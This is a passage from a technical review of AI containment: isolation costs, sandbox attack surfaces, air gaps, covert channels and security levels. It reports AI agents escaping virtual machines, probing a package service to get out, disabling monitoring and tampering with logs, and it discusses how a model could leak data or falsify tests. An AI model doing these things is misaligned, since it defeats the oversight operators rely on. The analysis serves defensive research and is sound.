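The overhead is proportionally larger for tool sandboxes. On the Airlock board, the virtual machine that enforces the rules took one of the three virtual processors and 1 of the 3 gigabytes of memory. A thousand agents set up this way would need a terabyte of memory for the enforcing machines alone, although Abdollahi and colleagues did not try to find the minimum. Reserving whole cores for each agent would also be wasteful, because local work took only 18% of the average task without Airlock, so a core reserved for one sandbox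 would have been idle about four-fifths of the time.

Confidential mode on the H100 does not work when an operator divides the card between users, so a small model can leave much of it unused, and an idle GPU is much more expensive than an idle CPU core. *Confidential LLM Inference* found that a confidential GPU could cost twice as much per token as a confidential CPU for the smallest version of Llama 2 and small batches. The difference disappeared at batches of 128. An operator that gave every contained model its own machine would waste hardware in the same way with small models, but not with models that fill a server.

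GPUs can also sit idle waiting for data. Confidential H100 machines cannot send data directly from GPU memory to the network, which reduced transfer speeds between machines from 40 gigabytes per second to 3. Guillotine also forbids these direct transfers. The restriction would barely slow a model that fits in one server, but a model spread over many servers could spend much of its time waiting.

### What the special processors would require

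Most of Guillotine's hardware features, such as the lock on executable pages and the limit on interrupts, would probably take little extra circuitry. The expense would come from designing, testing and manufacturing a new chip for a small number of buyers. An advanced server processor commonly takes several years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If Guillotine's processor cost $500 million to develop, spreading that over 50,000 machines would add $10,000 to each, or about 4% of the price of eight H100 GPUs. Spreading it over 1,000 machines would add $500,000 to each, more than twice the price of the GPUs. The chip is affordable only if several companies buy it, and no company has much reason to order it first. Starting from an open RISC-V design might reduce the cost, since researchers have already tested an instruction for clearing hidden state on a RISC-V core.

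Operators can approximate much of the design with machines they can already buy.

| Guillotine feature | Closest option on existing machines | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor on its own cores | Reserve cores for it, as Quarantine does | Some privileged code stays on the guest's core |
| Separate memory and wiring | Move the checks to a network card with its own processor and memory | The card does not see requests to the GPU |
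| Lock on executable pages | Use the hypervisor's page table to forbid new executable pages | A model that took over the hypervisor could remove the restriction |
| Clearing hidden state | Overwrite the caches in software | Some traces may survive |
| Hardware limit on interrupts | Have the hypervisor core look for requests on its own schedule | The core stays busy even when there are none |
| Disconnecting cables and power | Install remotely controlled switches | Someone has to test them regularly |

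The network card looks like the most promising substitute, because it puts the checks on separate hardware without requiring a new processor. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest moving Airlock's rules, credentials and logs to such a card, and Nvidia promotes this approach in a design called Sentry. The card would still have to be the only route out of the machine.

### Writing and maintaining the software

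Airlock reuses Linux, OpenShell and existing firmware, but it still needed about 12,600 new lines of code. A Guillotine hypervisor would also need its own device drivers, and a formal proof would add years of specialist work.

Once the system is running, people have to keep its rules up to date. At Maiti's company, each type of agent may contact only a short list of services. Large services often change their IP addresses, so engineers have to update the lists or use software that tracks domain names instead. Developers also sometimes need temporary exceptions. An audit of the company's nine agents found different software versions and uneven security settings across machines, which suggests that keeping even nine agents consistently configured takes continuous work.

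Better engineering can also pay for itself. The modified software that Asad and Grunseid tested cut the performance loss from more than a third to about 1%. An AI company that serves millions of users could afford a team to do this work, while a small laboratory would probably have to accept the slower version.

### Lost usefulness

An agent without network access cannot install a missing compiler, download a dataset or look up documentation. Nagashima leaves internet access on by default in KVM-Agent for this reason. OpenAI made a similar compromise before the July incident, running some research jobs offline but giving others limited access to web pages or software packages because they needed it.

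Removing access can make an agent's task impossible. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to get out through the package service. Another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its environment, and it left a note in the package service asking for the file. Losing access can therefore make an agent less useful and also create a security problem if nobody adapts its tasks to the restrictions.

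For a fixed test, the operator can avoid this by putting every necessary file in the sandbox beforehand. Ordinary customers' work is harder to prepare for. A programmer who asks an agent to repair an unfamiliar project often doesn't know which packages it will need, and a stored copy of the most popular ones will sometimes lack the right version. Strict isolation is therefore much better suited to evaluations than to commercial coding agents.

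Isolation can also delay training and research, as it did at OpenAI. According to its August account, the company immediately stopped jobs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs individually. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many jobs involving Astra, then unreleased, were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first.

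OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays" but published no total. Outside experts estimated that investigating the incident used $4 million to $15 million of computing power (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

Isolation caused only part of this delay, since OpenAI also wanted wider monitoring and better evidence that its models were aligned before it started the largest run. Much of the remaining delay came from adding protection to systems that researchers were already using. A company that built the isolation first would avoid some of that delay.

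### Who would pay

The operator would pay first but could pass some of the cost on to customers. A service that became 3% slower could charge about 3% more and lose few customers. The costs of delayed research and a new processor are harder to pass on, because the company incurs them before it has anything to sell, and a competitor that avoids them may release its model sooner.

Mickens and colleagues argue that isolation is worth the effort because it could prevent existential harm. They compare AI with climate change and social media, where people identified the problems early but acted late. This is a good argument for society as a whole, but it doesn't show that a company would gain by paying for isolation. Suppose isolation costs a company $500 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 1,000. The expected benefit to society is $1 billion a year,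 twice the cost. But a company worth $100 billion can lose only about that much, so its own expected benefit is about $100 million a year, a fifth of the cost.

The same arithmetic limits the safe harbour that Mickens and colleagues propose. Reducing a company's liability is worth at most the damages it expects to pay, which are $100 million in this example. The safe harbour might persuade a company to adopt cheap measures, but not ones that cost $500 million. A legal requirement would work better for expensive measures because it would apply to competitors too.

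People also avoid isolation even when it is free. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports a survey of 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Fewer than 40% of those users ran their agents in a sandbox, although free sandboxes are available. The obstacles included difficult installation, setting up tools and logins again, and sharing files with the sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal and university networks and calls the survey informal, so the percentage is only a rough guide. The result fits with Linux's practice of leaving its stronger processor defences off because they slow programs down.

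OpenAI, by contrast, accepted a 20% monitoring overhead and a two-week pause without any law requiring them, but only after its agents had broken into another company's systems and Astra had shown signs of dangerous hacking ability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that laboratories and countries should start building tools to coordinate such slowdowns, Forlini reports. Large AI companies will probably accept isolation that adds a few percent of overhead, especially after an incident. They are unlikely to order a new processor or accept long delays unless their competitors have to do the same.

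## Comparison with containers and other software sandboxes

AI companies already use isolation that is mostly software on ordinary machines. Prasakis lists 22 sandboxes for AI agents. Twelve run the agent in a virtual machine, seven rely on the host's own kernel, and three use a language runtime or a mixture. The sandboxes built into the leading coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, do not use virtual machines. A hypervisor usually has more overhead than these alternatives, so to justify using one, it has to expose less of the host to attack.

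### What an attacker inside can reach

A system-call filter leaves a program on the host's kernel but limits the requests it can make. Linux's version, seccomp, checks each system call against a list of rules, then allows the call, returns an error or kills the program. The rules can check the call's number and the values of its arguments, but if an argument is a pointer, they cannot read the memory it refers to. Programs pass file names as pointers, so seccomp can stop a program from opening any files but cannot block only files with certain names.

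Agent sandboxes use other kernel features to control file access. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes the company's open-source sandbox, which uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS to limit a program to chosen folders. It also sends the program's network traffic through a proxy. An attacker inside the sandbox can still reach the host kernel code that handles permitted system calls, and one flaw in that code could be enough to escape.

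*Sandlock*, another sandbox of this type, is meant for very short jobs. Agents often run Python snippets that finish in 50 milliseconds, and *Sandlock* (2026) argues that setting up a container or microVM is excessive for such a job. It is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds and to restrict each stage of a task differently, so that the stage that reads untrusted web pages can have fewer permissions than the stage that plans the work. All the stages still share the host's kernel.

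A container gives its programs a restricted view of the machine. Linux namespaces give them a separate file system, process list and network, and control groups limit their memory and processor time. System calls still go directly to the host's kernel. The default filter in Docker, the most widely used container software, blocks about 44 of them, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 361 that it allows unconditionally. An operator can make a container much more secure by writing a stricter filter, removing administrator privileges and disconnecting the network, so containers vary widely in strength.

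gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary unprivileged program written in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. When a program in the container makes a system call, gVisor redirects the call to the Sentry, which handles most calls itself. The Sentry passes file requests to a separate helper program, the Gofer. According to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), the redirection uses either a method based on seccomp or the processor's virtualization features, and neither method starts a guest kernel.

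An attacker in gVisor has to take over the Sentry before they can make arbitrary system calls to the host. Even then, the Sentry has only a restricted view of the host and runs under its own filter (van Rijn and Rellermeyer, 2021, *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms*). Under gVisor, containers can still share cached copies of the same host files. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* studies leaks through that cache, which also affect virtual machines.

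WebAssembly places the isolation boundary inside a language runtime. A developer compiles a program into a simple instruction format, and the runtime translates it into machine code with checks that confine it to its own block of memory. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) calls the runtime a small virtual machine, but it does not use the processor's virtualization features. The program cannot make system calls and can only call functions that the host provides. An attacker can therefore reach those functions and the runtime's translator, and a flaw in the translator could give the attacker whatever access the runtime's process has. This boundary can be very narrow, but WebAssembly suits small tools better than coding agents, which need shells, compilers and package managers written for a full operating system.

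A guest in a virtual machine makes its system calls to its own kernel. On a Linux host, an attacker who controls that kernel can reach two kinds of host code, KVM in the host's kernel and a host process that imitates the guest's devices. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer counted more than 40 imitated devices in QEMU, a general-purpose program of this second kind, 16 in Cloud Hypervisor and 7 in Firecracker. Imitating fewer devices leaves less host code for the guest to attack.

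Firecracker also runs its device process under a system-call filter, so an attacker who takes over that process still has limited access to the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that uses Firecracker to run agents, for two reasons. Firecracker starts fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine, and it provides a virtual socket, a direct channel between guest and host through which the host can offer only the services it selects. The socket resembles a Guillotine port, but the checks run on a host that shares its processor with the guest.

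### Five products under the same tests

In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared three microVM products, gVisor and a container product called Daytona. They installed all five on one physical server with default settings. They recorded the system calls each product made to the host during a light workload, which printed a line of text 100 times, and a heavier one, which ran a short Python data-analysis program 100 times. They then ran probes inside the sandboxes to find out what a hostile program could use or learn. They also reviewed two years of published flaws, the speed of updates, and each project's public testing.

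Their probes covered 14 attack primitives, which are system features that past attacks have used to take over a kernel or escape from a container. Another 28 probes looked for information about the host.

| | arrakis | E2B | microsandbox | gVisor | Daytona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Cloud Hypervisor microVM | Firecracker microVM | libkrun microVM | User-space kernel | Container |
| Distinct host system calls, light workload | 5 | 13 | 22 | 33 | 57 |
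| Distinct host system calls, heavy workload | 8 | 13 | 25 | 41 | 62 |
| Host system calls the filter permits | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, number not established | 55 | No filter | 84 | No filter |
| Attack primitives reachable, of 14 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| Probes that revealed host details, of 28 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Flaws published in 24 months (those that might allow an escape) | 2 (1) | 2 (2) | 0 | 3 (0) | 4 (4) |
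| Age of the isolation software in use | Over 471 days | 399 days if self-hosted | Updated every 1–3 months | Current | Current |

MicroVMs do better on counts of distinct system calls, but these counts can mislead because they measure normal work rather than an attack. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer found that gVisor and similar "secure containers" made more calls to the host than ordinary containers, which gave them a larger attack surface by the study's measure. But an ordinary program in a container uses only some of the calls available to it, while a hostile one could try hundreds of others. In gVisor, the extra calls come from the Sentry, which an attacker would first have to take over. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer concluded that the advantage of secure containers must come from their additional layers of defence.

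The number of system calls a filter permits is a better guide, because it limits what an attacker can do after taking over the process next to the host. By this measure, the Firecracker product was the most restricted of those with a known count. Not every virtual machine product has this second layer, since microsandbox had no filter.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov use the 14 primitives to rank the products, with gVisor first and arrakis last, but the danger a primitive poses depends on the type of sandbox. A program inside a microVM makes its system calls to the guest's kernel, so exploiting most of these primitives would give an attacker control of the guest, not the host. In a container, the same attack would target the host's kernel. Microsandbox and Daytona both score 11, but that doesn't mean they are equally easy to escape from. Arrakis scored worst partly because its default guest could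 create its own virtual machines, which let ordinary programs in the guest reach more virtualization code. Its developers could remove that feature without changing the hypervisor.

Information leaks correlate more closely with the type of isolation. Daytona revealed the host's kernel version, processor model and disk serial numbers, among other details. A serial number would let an AI model recognise the same physical machine in a later session. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and model name because its developers had not yet replaced the two files containing this information with artificial ones.

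Daytona's results are not typical of all containers, because it started its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which switches off several of the usual protections. Operators could not change this without editing the source code. A carefully configured container would have done better, although it would still have shared the host's kernel. Linux had about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years, compared with 11 for the five isolation engines together. Most of the Linux flaws would not help an attacker escape, but a container exposes far more of the affected code than gVisor or a microVM does.

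### Old versions and unsearched code

The maintainers of the isolation engines usually released a fix the day they announced a flaw. Products built on those engines often took much longer to adopt the fix. Arrakis had kept the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for more than 471 days, during which 12 newer versions came out. The default engine version for self-hosted E2B had not changed for 399 days, and E2B does not publish which version its cloud service uses.

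These figures measure the age of the software, so they overstate how long a known flaw stayed open. At the time of the study, arrakis had lacked the fix for one serious flaw for at least 90 days, and E2B for at least 44. That is still ample time for an attacker who reads security announcements, and a capable model could read all of them.

gVisor users had the opposite experience. Google usually fixes a flaw first and announces it later, so people running the current version had the fixes for four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the announcements. Daytona was also up to date because it took its container engine from Docker. The product with the weakest isolation therefore received fixes faster than two of the microVM products.

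A short list of published flaws can also mean that few people have looked. Libkrun had none, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov left it out of their ranking by published flaws because they found no published security study of it and no sign of fuzzing. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. gVisor has continuous public fuzzing. Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing programs, but its automated checks only confirm that they compile. An outside auditor later found a serious flaw by hand in code that one of the 18 programs could have tested. Firecracker has no public fuzzing, although Amazon probably fuzzes it privately.

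None of the five products combined a microVM with continuous public fuzzing. Combining them would be a fairly easy improvement, since Cloud Hypervisor's developers have already written the fuzzing programs and would mainly need to run them.

### Is a virtual machine always stronger?

Most microVMs rely on the host's operating system, as gVisor does, because KVM is part of the Linux kernel and the device process makes system calls like any other program. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) makes a common argument for virtual machines, that gVisor is weaker than full virtualization because of this reliance. Products differ instead in how much of the host's kernel an attacker can reach and through which code.

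The argument for microVMs is much stronger against ordinary containers, which give an attacker direct access to the host's kernel from the start. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but does not claim the same of every sandbox that shares a kernel. Seatbelt also shares the host's kernel but enforces detailed rules inside it, so how it compares with a microVM depends on the attack. Anthropic's deployment guide gives gVisor and virtual machines the same isolation rating when set up correctly, and warns that a virtual machine is not automatically more secure.

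Andronchik and Lokhmakov's evidence supports that warning. gVisor was the only product they rated as resistant to escape without a caveat. In the two-year period, it had no published flaw that might have allowed an escape, while Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor had three between them. Firecracker shows why a small attack surface is not enough. Its filter was the tightest in the study, but both of its flaws were in its own code, on the attacker's side of the filter. Still, three flaws against none is a small difference, and people look harder for flaws in some of these projects than in others.

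A virtual machine is not always the stronger sandbox, and well-maintained gVisor is probably a better choice than a microVM product that nobody has updated for a year. gVisor can also run inside a microVM, so that an attacker needs a flaw in both.

Virtual machines can be hardened further, however, because an operator can give the hypervisor its own cores and developers can formally verify a small hypervisor. gVisor has to imitate so much of Linux that a comparable proof would be very difficult. These advantages would matter most against side channels and unpublished flaws, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study excluded. An operator containing a hostile model should give these advantages more weight than one running ordinary agent code.

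### A model against an ordinary virtual machine

In August 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits reported that agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber had repeatedly escaped from an ordinary virtual machine. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, says this kind of containment will not work and quotes the firm's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface to hold a modern agent with hacking skills. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) calls for virtualization software with a minimal attack surface and for faster patching. It also reports that Firecracker provided some containment, though vulnerabilities remained.

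Both conclusions identify the amount of code a guest can reach as the problem, but they differ on whether a smaller and better-maintained virtual machine would be enough. The long delays at arrakis and E2B suggest that faster patching would help a good deal against known flaws. But a patch exists only after somebody has found and reported the flaw, so no update policy would stop a model from immediately using a new flaw it had found itself.

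Developers can use the same models to search their own code before an attacker does. But they can hope to find every flaw only in a small codebase, so reducing the attack surface is the more important half of InfoQ's advice.

The August result is strong evidence against relying on an ordinary virtual machine as the only barrier around a model with these skills. It does not show that containers or gVisor would have done better. A model that can get through a hypervisor could probably attack the host's kernel at least as easily from inside a container. OpenAI's agents also escaped from some virtual machines in later tests, so the problem was not limited to one firm's setup.

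A fair comparison would give one model the same time and tools to try to escape each kind of sandbox. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov knew of a benchmark of how well models escape sandboxes, but it covered only containers. It also plants the flaws in advance, so it measures a model's skill at exploiting a weakness rather than how many weaknesses a real product has. Until someone runs the wider comparison, the case for using minimal microVMs to contain a model that can hack rests mainly on their design.

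### Anthropic's three choices

Anthropic uses a different mechanism in each of three products, and chose them according to what the agent needs and who is using it.

On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in gVisor on Anthropic's servers. The files disappear when the session ends, and the code has no access to the user's computer. The sandbox therefore mainly has to protect Anthropic's systems and isolate customers from one another, which is a familiar problem for cloud companies.

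Claude Code needs a programmer's own files and tools, so it uses an operating-system sandbox on the programmer's computer. Agents can read files but can write only inside the project folder, and they have no network access by default. Anthropic found that this reduced permission requests by 84%. The sandbox shares the computer's kernel and allows exceptions. Anthropic accepted this because programmers can usually understand the commands they approve. Claude Cowork runs code in a full virtual machine because its users often cannot understand such commands.

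Anthropic thus used the strongest isolation for the agent whose users were least able to supervise it. Matching isolation to users' ability to supervise makes sense when the main risks are mistakes and malicious instructions from outside, and when the same models run in all three products. It would be the wrong approach for a hostile model, because even an expert could approve a harmful command that the model had made look routine. The operator would instead need to choose the isolation based on what the model could do after an escape.

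Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor were dependable across the three products, and that the part that failed was its own network proxy. The company had expected something like this. Before launching code execution on claude.ai, it focused its reviews on the newer parts it had built, because skilled attackers had already spent years testing gVisor and seccomp. OpenAI's package service fits the same pattern because it was also a supporting service around the sandbox.

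This record is useful, but it comes from products in ordinary use, where most agents are not trying to escape. Trail of Bits tested the boundary directly, and the mature software failed. Operators should therefore prefer software that others have attacked for years and keep their own additions small, but they should not assume that software with a good history will withstand a more capable attacker. A first version of Guillotine would have no such history, because its processors, hypervisor and device drivers would all be new. Formal proofs and deliberate attacks before deployment would have to make up for that.

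## Comparison with air gaps, separate machines and confidential computing

A model could attack the code in a hypervisor or software sandbox. Operators can rely less on that code by changing the hardware around the model. They can give it its own machine, disconnect that machine from outside networks, or use a link that carries data in only one direction. Confidential virtual machines also rely on hardware, but they are meant to protect the guest from its host rather than to contain the guest.

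### What each measure prevents

A dedicated machine runs one model or agent and nothing else. It shares no processor, memory bus or disk with other workloads, which removes the timing channels that depend on sharing them. It does not restrict network access, so OpenAI's agents could still have reached the internet through the package service in July 2026 if each had had its own computer. Reusing the machine is also risky. Babcock and colleagues worried that an AI might leave dormant copies of itself in firmware, the software built into components such as disks and network cards. Erasing the disk would not remove such a copy, so the operator would have to check or replace the firmware before reusing the machine.

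An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a system and the outside world. A large model usually needs many processors, so the gap often surrounds a whole cluster whose machines can still communicate with each other. People carry data across the gap on disks. AI companies' customers already use air gaps for privacy. Haslam (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, reports that air-gapped servers have become vital to some large users of AI. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary of draft NIST guidance, lists air-gapping as a measure sometimes used to protect training data.

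A one-way link, or data diode, has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can travel back. An inbound link lets an operator load files into an isolated cluster without giving the cluster a way to send anything out. An outbound link suits logs, because a hostile model would get no reply and could not alter entries that had already left, though it might still put harmful text in them. The receiver cannot confirm that data arrived, so the sender has to repeat them or add error correction. A service that answers questions needs data to travel both ways. Two diodes pointing in opposite directions would allow this, but the model could then exchange messages with the outside, and safety would depend on the checks at each end.

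A confidential virtual machine prevents the host from reading or changing the guest's memory. In AMD's version, which Zhou and colleagues describe, the processor encrypts each guest's memory with a separate key and keeps a table of which guest owns each page. These protections do not restrict the guest, and the hypervisor still decides which physical memory and devices the guest can use, as it does for an ordinary virtual machine.

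### Supervised use and reachable code

A hypervisor lets people supervise a model while it runs, which an air gap cannot do. It can allow one web request and refuse the next, record both, and pause the model while someone examines its memory. An air gap blocks every outside connection, including useful ones, and does not record what the model tried to do.

In return, an air gap removes most of the code that a model could attack, including the services that a hypervisor would let it use. Without a connection, a model that took over every machine in the cluster still could not send data to an outside server. An air gap is also harder to misconfigure than a firewall. A wrong setting was enough to connect Anthropic's evaluations to the internet, which could not happen on a machine with no cable or wireless hardware.

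OpenAI's training cluster shows how an air gap differs from a strict firewall. The company kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and its own agents found that these were the weak points. An air-gapped cluster would have to run those services internally or do without them.

The air gap also has to enclose the inference stack, along with the tool sandbox and the agent loop, because the loop calls the model at every step. This is practical for an AI company testing its own model but not for a customer who rents access to one.

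Babcock and colleagues concluded that an air gap would not be enough for laboratory tests, because it does not protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware from the AI. For example, a model that controlled the machine it was being tested on might falsify its results, and the researchers could then decide that it was safe and connect it to the internet. Babcock and colleagues instead imagined a cluster with no internet connection in which every machine ran a privileged enforcer alongside the untrusted AI. This amounts to a hypervisor inside an air gap, which is better than either measure alone.

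An air gap can also limit what a model learns about its surroundings. Babcock and colleagues note that researchers control all the information a contained AI receives, so they can withhold details of the containment system more easily than a company can keep secrets from hackers. Withholding details works less well with today's language models, whose training data probably include the source code of Linux and other public software. It could still work for a new hypervisor whose design had never been online.

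An air gap still leaves people as a route in and out, because somebody has to bring in files and read the model's answers. A persuasive answer can have effects outside even if the machine has no network. Malicious software can also get through. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control systems had no internet connection.

### Channels that cross an air gap

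Computers give off heat, sound, light and radio waves, and their power use varies with their work. In laboratory experiments, researchers have used all of these to send data from a disconnected computer to a receiver. Heat carried a few bits an hour, sound carried tens or hundreds of bits a second, and radio, light and power lines carried roughly a thousand bits a second, though a few experiments were faster. Most experiments needed a receiver within a few metres, and somebody has to put the receiver there or take over a device already in place.

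At 1,000 bits per second, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second, while leaking 2 terabytes of model weights would take about 500 years. As with the slow channels inside a processor, the main danger is to keys and short messages.

Spies have exploited accidental emissions for decades, so defences already exist. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for facilities that hold the most valuable AI models, includes several of them. Rooms must have radio shielding, a conditioned power supply and sound insulation. They must have no windows unless safety rules require them, and staff cannot bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. These measures cover all the channels above except heat, which is the slowest.

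A computer running a hostile model could be harder to shield than an ordinary one, because the model might deliberately choose computations that produce the strongest signal. Operators should therefore test the shielding with software designed to transmit. The draft does not specify how much shielding the equipment racks need.

### Why confidential computing points the other way

Containment reverses the roles that confidential computing assumes, because the operator trusts the host and wants to protect it and everyone else from the guest.

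If an operator put a suspect model in a confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor could still restrict its devices and shut it down, but could no longer read its memory or registers. Investigators examining a halted model at Guillotine's "severed" level would see only encrypted data. In AMD's design, the guest also controls which pages of memory it shares with the host, so a monitor on the host could read only the pages that the suspect guest had shared.

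The monitor could run inside the protected machine, as it does in KNOX, but then a model that took over the guest's kernel could attack it. AMD's processors offer a possible solution, because they divide a confidential virtual machine into privilege levels, and software at the top level can access all of the guest's memory by default. Zhou and colleagues built VeriSMo, a small verified program that runs at this level and replaces some of the security services the hypervisor can no longer provide. One service locks the guest kernel's code and stops the kernel from executing any other memory, much like Guillotine's lock on executable pages. The guest has to request the lock, so an operator would need to apply it before the model started. A monitor at the same level could examine a model hidden from the host, though VeriSMo itself does not monitor AI systems.

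Airlock solves the problem by keeping its supervisor in a second confidential virtual machine. Abdollahi and colleagues compare three arrangements:

- If the supervisor runs on an ordinary host, an agent that takes over the host can change the rules and the logs.
- If the supervisor and the agent share one confidential virtual machine, the host cannot interfere with either, but the agent can attack the supervisor from inside.
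- If each has its own confidential virtual machine, neither the agent nor the host can control the supervisor.

The danger in the first arrangement is real, since Abdollahi and colleagues report that audits found agents disabling monitoring and tampering with logs to hide their actions.

Airlock protects the agent's machine from the host as well as the supervisor's. If only the supervisor were confidential, the host could read the agent's memory, which would help investigators, but it could also pass data to and from the agent without the supervisor's knowledge. An agent that had taken over the host could then bypass the rules. Airlock's firmware therefore lets the agent's machine share memory only with the supervisor's, whereas an ordinary confidential virtual machine can choose to share memory with the host, which makes it awkward for containment.

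The supervisor can still inspect only the agent's requests, not the agent's memory or the model's calculations. In the experiments, those calculations ran on OpenAI's servers. Guillotine would give investigators more to examine, but it requires them to trust the host's hypervisor completely. Airlock is the better choice if an operator thinks the host might be compromised, and Guillotine is better if the operator most needs to inspect the model's internals.

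Airlock would also need further work to run on today's common server processors. Abdollahi and colleagues expect that Intel's confidential virtual machines could support the design with changes to Intel's trusted software, and that adapting AMD's would be harder.

### RAND's five security levels

Most plans for highly isolated AI facilities have come from efforts to prevent theft. The US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

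| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept on servers and never on personal devices |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
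| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on the rate of output; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, responses that always take the same time; eight independent layers |

The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts also disagreed about whether limiting the output rate would work without disrupting legitimate use. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible, and exempted models serving customers from complete network isolation because they have to be online.

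Later work has made the levels more concrete. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns SL3 into 262 controls that a company could introduce within 6 to 12 months. SL5 is much further off, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, AI companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so its draft standard concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare.

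The draft puts model development, training and internal use on an air-gapped network. Smaller "weight enclaves" inside this network hold the most sensitive models and run only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Model-written experiments run outside the enclaves, in restricted virtual or physical machines. Hardware limits how quickly data can leave an enclave, and anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. This limit could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

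RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that only runs trained models, and concludes that proven technology is enough to build one today. The facility would use one-way links, strict separation between its parts, and formal proofs for the most important components. Its purpose is much narrower than what RAND considered in 2024, which is why the two conclusions seem to conflict. It has few connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND's conclusion that it can be built does not mean that anyone has shown it working, and RAND recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes.

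### Keeping thieves out and keeping a model in

A model that tries to copy itself to another computer is in effect stealing its own weights, so many defences against weight theft also apply. To make the theft of 2 terabytes of weights take at least a year, an operator would have to limit outgoing data to about 0.5 megabits per second, which is still enough for roughly 16,000 tokens of text a second. The limit works whether the thief is a foreign agency or the model, even if nobody notices the attempt.

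Tying weights to particular machines also helps against both theft and escape, because a stolen copy that could not run elsewhere would be of little use to a thief or an escaping model. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes such a scheme from the company OPAQUE, although the company's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. The SL5 draft's rule that GPUs may run only signed programs would also help with containment, since Guillotine's lock on executable pages does not cover GPU programs. According to the draft, an attacker might combine approved operations to leak data, so the hardware may need to check their order too.

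However, a model can do harm without sending out its weights. At 0.5 megabits per second, it could send a 2,000-word message in about a fifth of a second, which could contain instructions for an accomplice, a plan for an attack or a deceptive research result. Some valuable secrets are just as small. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation can reveal some of the methods behind an AI system. Limiting the amount of data protects the weights, but stopping a harmful message requires checking its content.

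The two aims also lead to different views of the model. Anti-theft measures treat it as the thing to protect, and containment treats it as a possible attacker. Mickens and colleagues make a similar distinction between their work and RAND's. In a few places, a measure that is sensible against thieves would make containment harder:

- The SL5 draft requires GPUs to hide their memory from the host. A thief who took over the host could not read the weights, but a hypervisor could not inspect the model either.
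- The draft suggests removing a model's chain of thought before an answer leaves the enclave, which saves bandwidth. A monitor outside would lose one of its best sources of evidence, so the monitor would have to read the text inside the enclave first.
- It also suggests sending out only high-level plans for less capable models to carry out. This reduces the data leaving the enclave, but it would let a hostile model direct other models that have fewer restrictions.

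Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models as a kind of insider threat and expect defences against them to overlap substantially with those against states, but leave measures specific to such models for a later version. An SL5 facility would be a good place to contain a dangerous model if its operator added a trustworthy monitor inside the enclave and controlled what people did with the model's answers.

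### The options compared

Operators can combine most of these measures. For a model they seriously suspect, the strongest arrangement available today is probably a small hypervisor on dedicated machines inside an air gap, with a one-way link for the logs. A commercial service cannot use an air gap, so it depends much more on the hypervisor and the monitor. The table compares each measure on its own as a way of containing a model.

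| Measure | What the operator trusts | What remains exposed | Relative cost | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine | The processor, the hypervisor and usually the host's operating system | Hypervisor and device code, shared caches, every service the guest can reach | Low | Yes |
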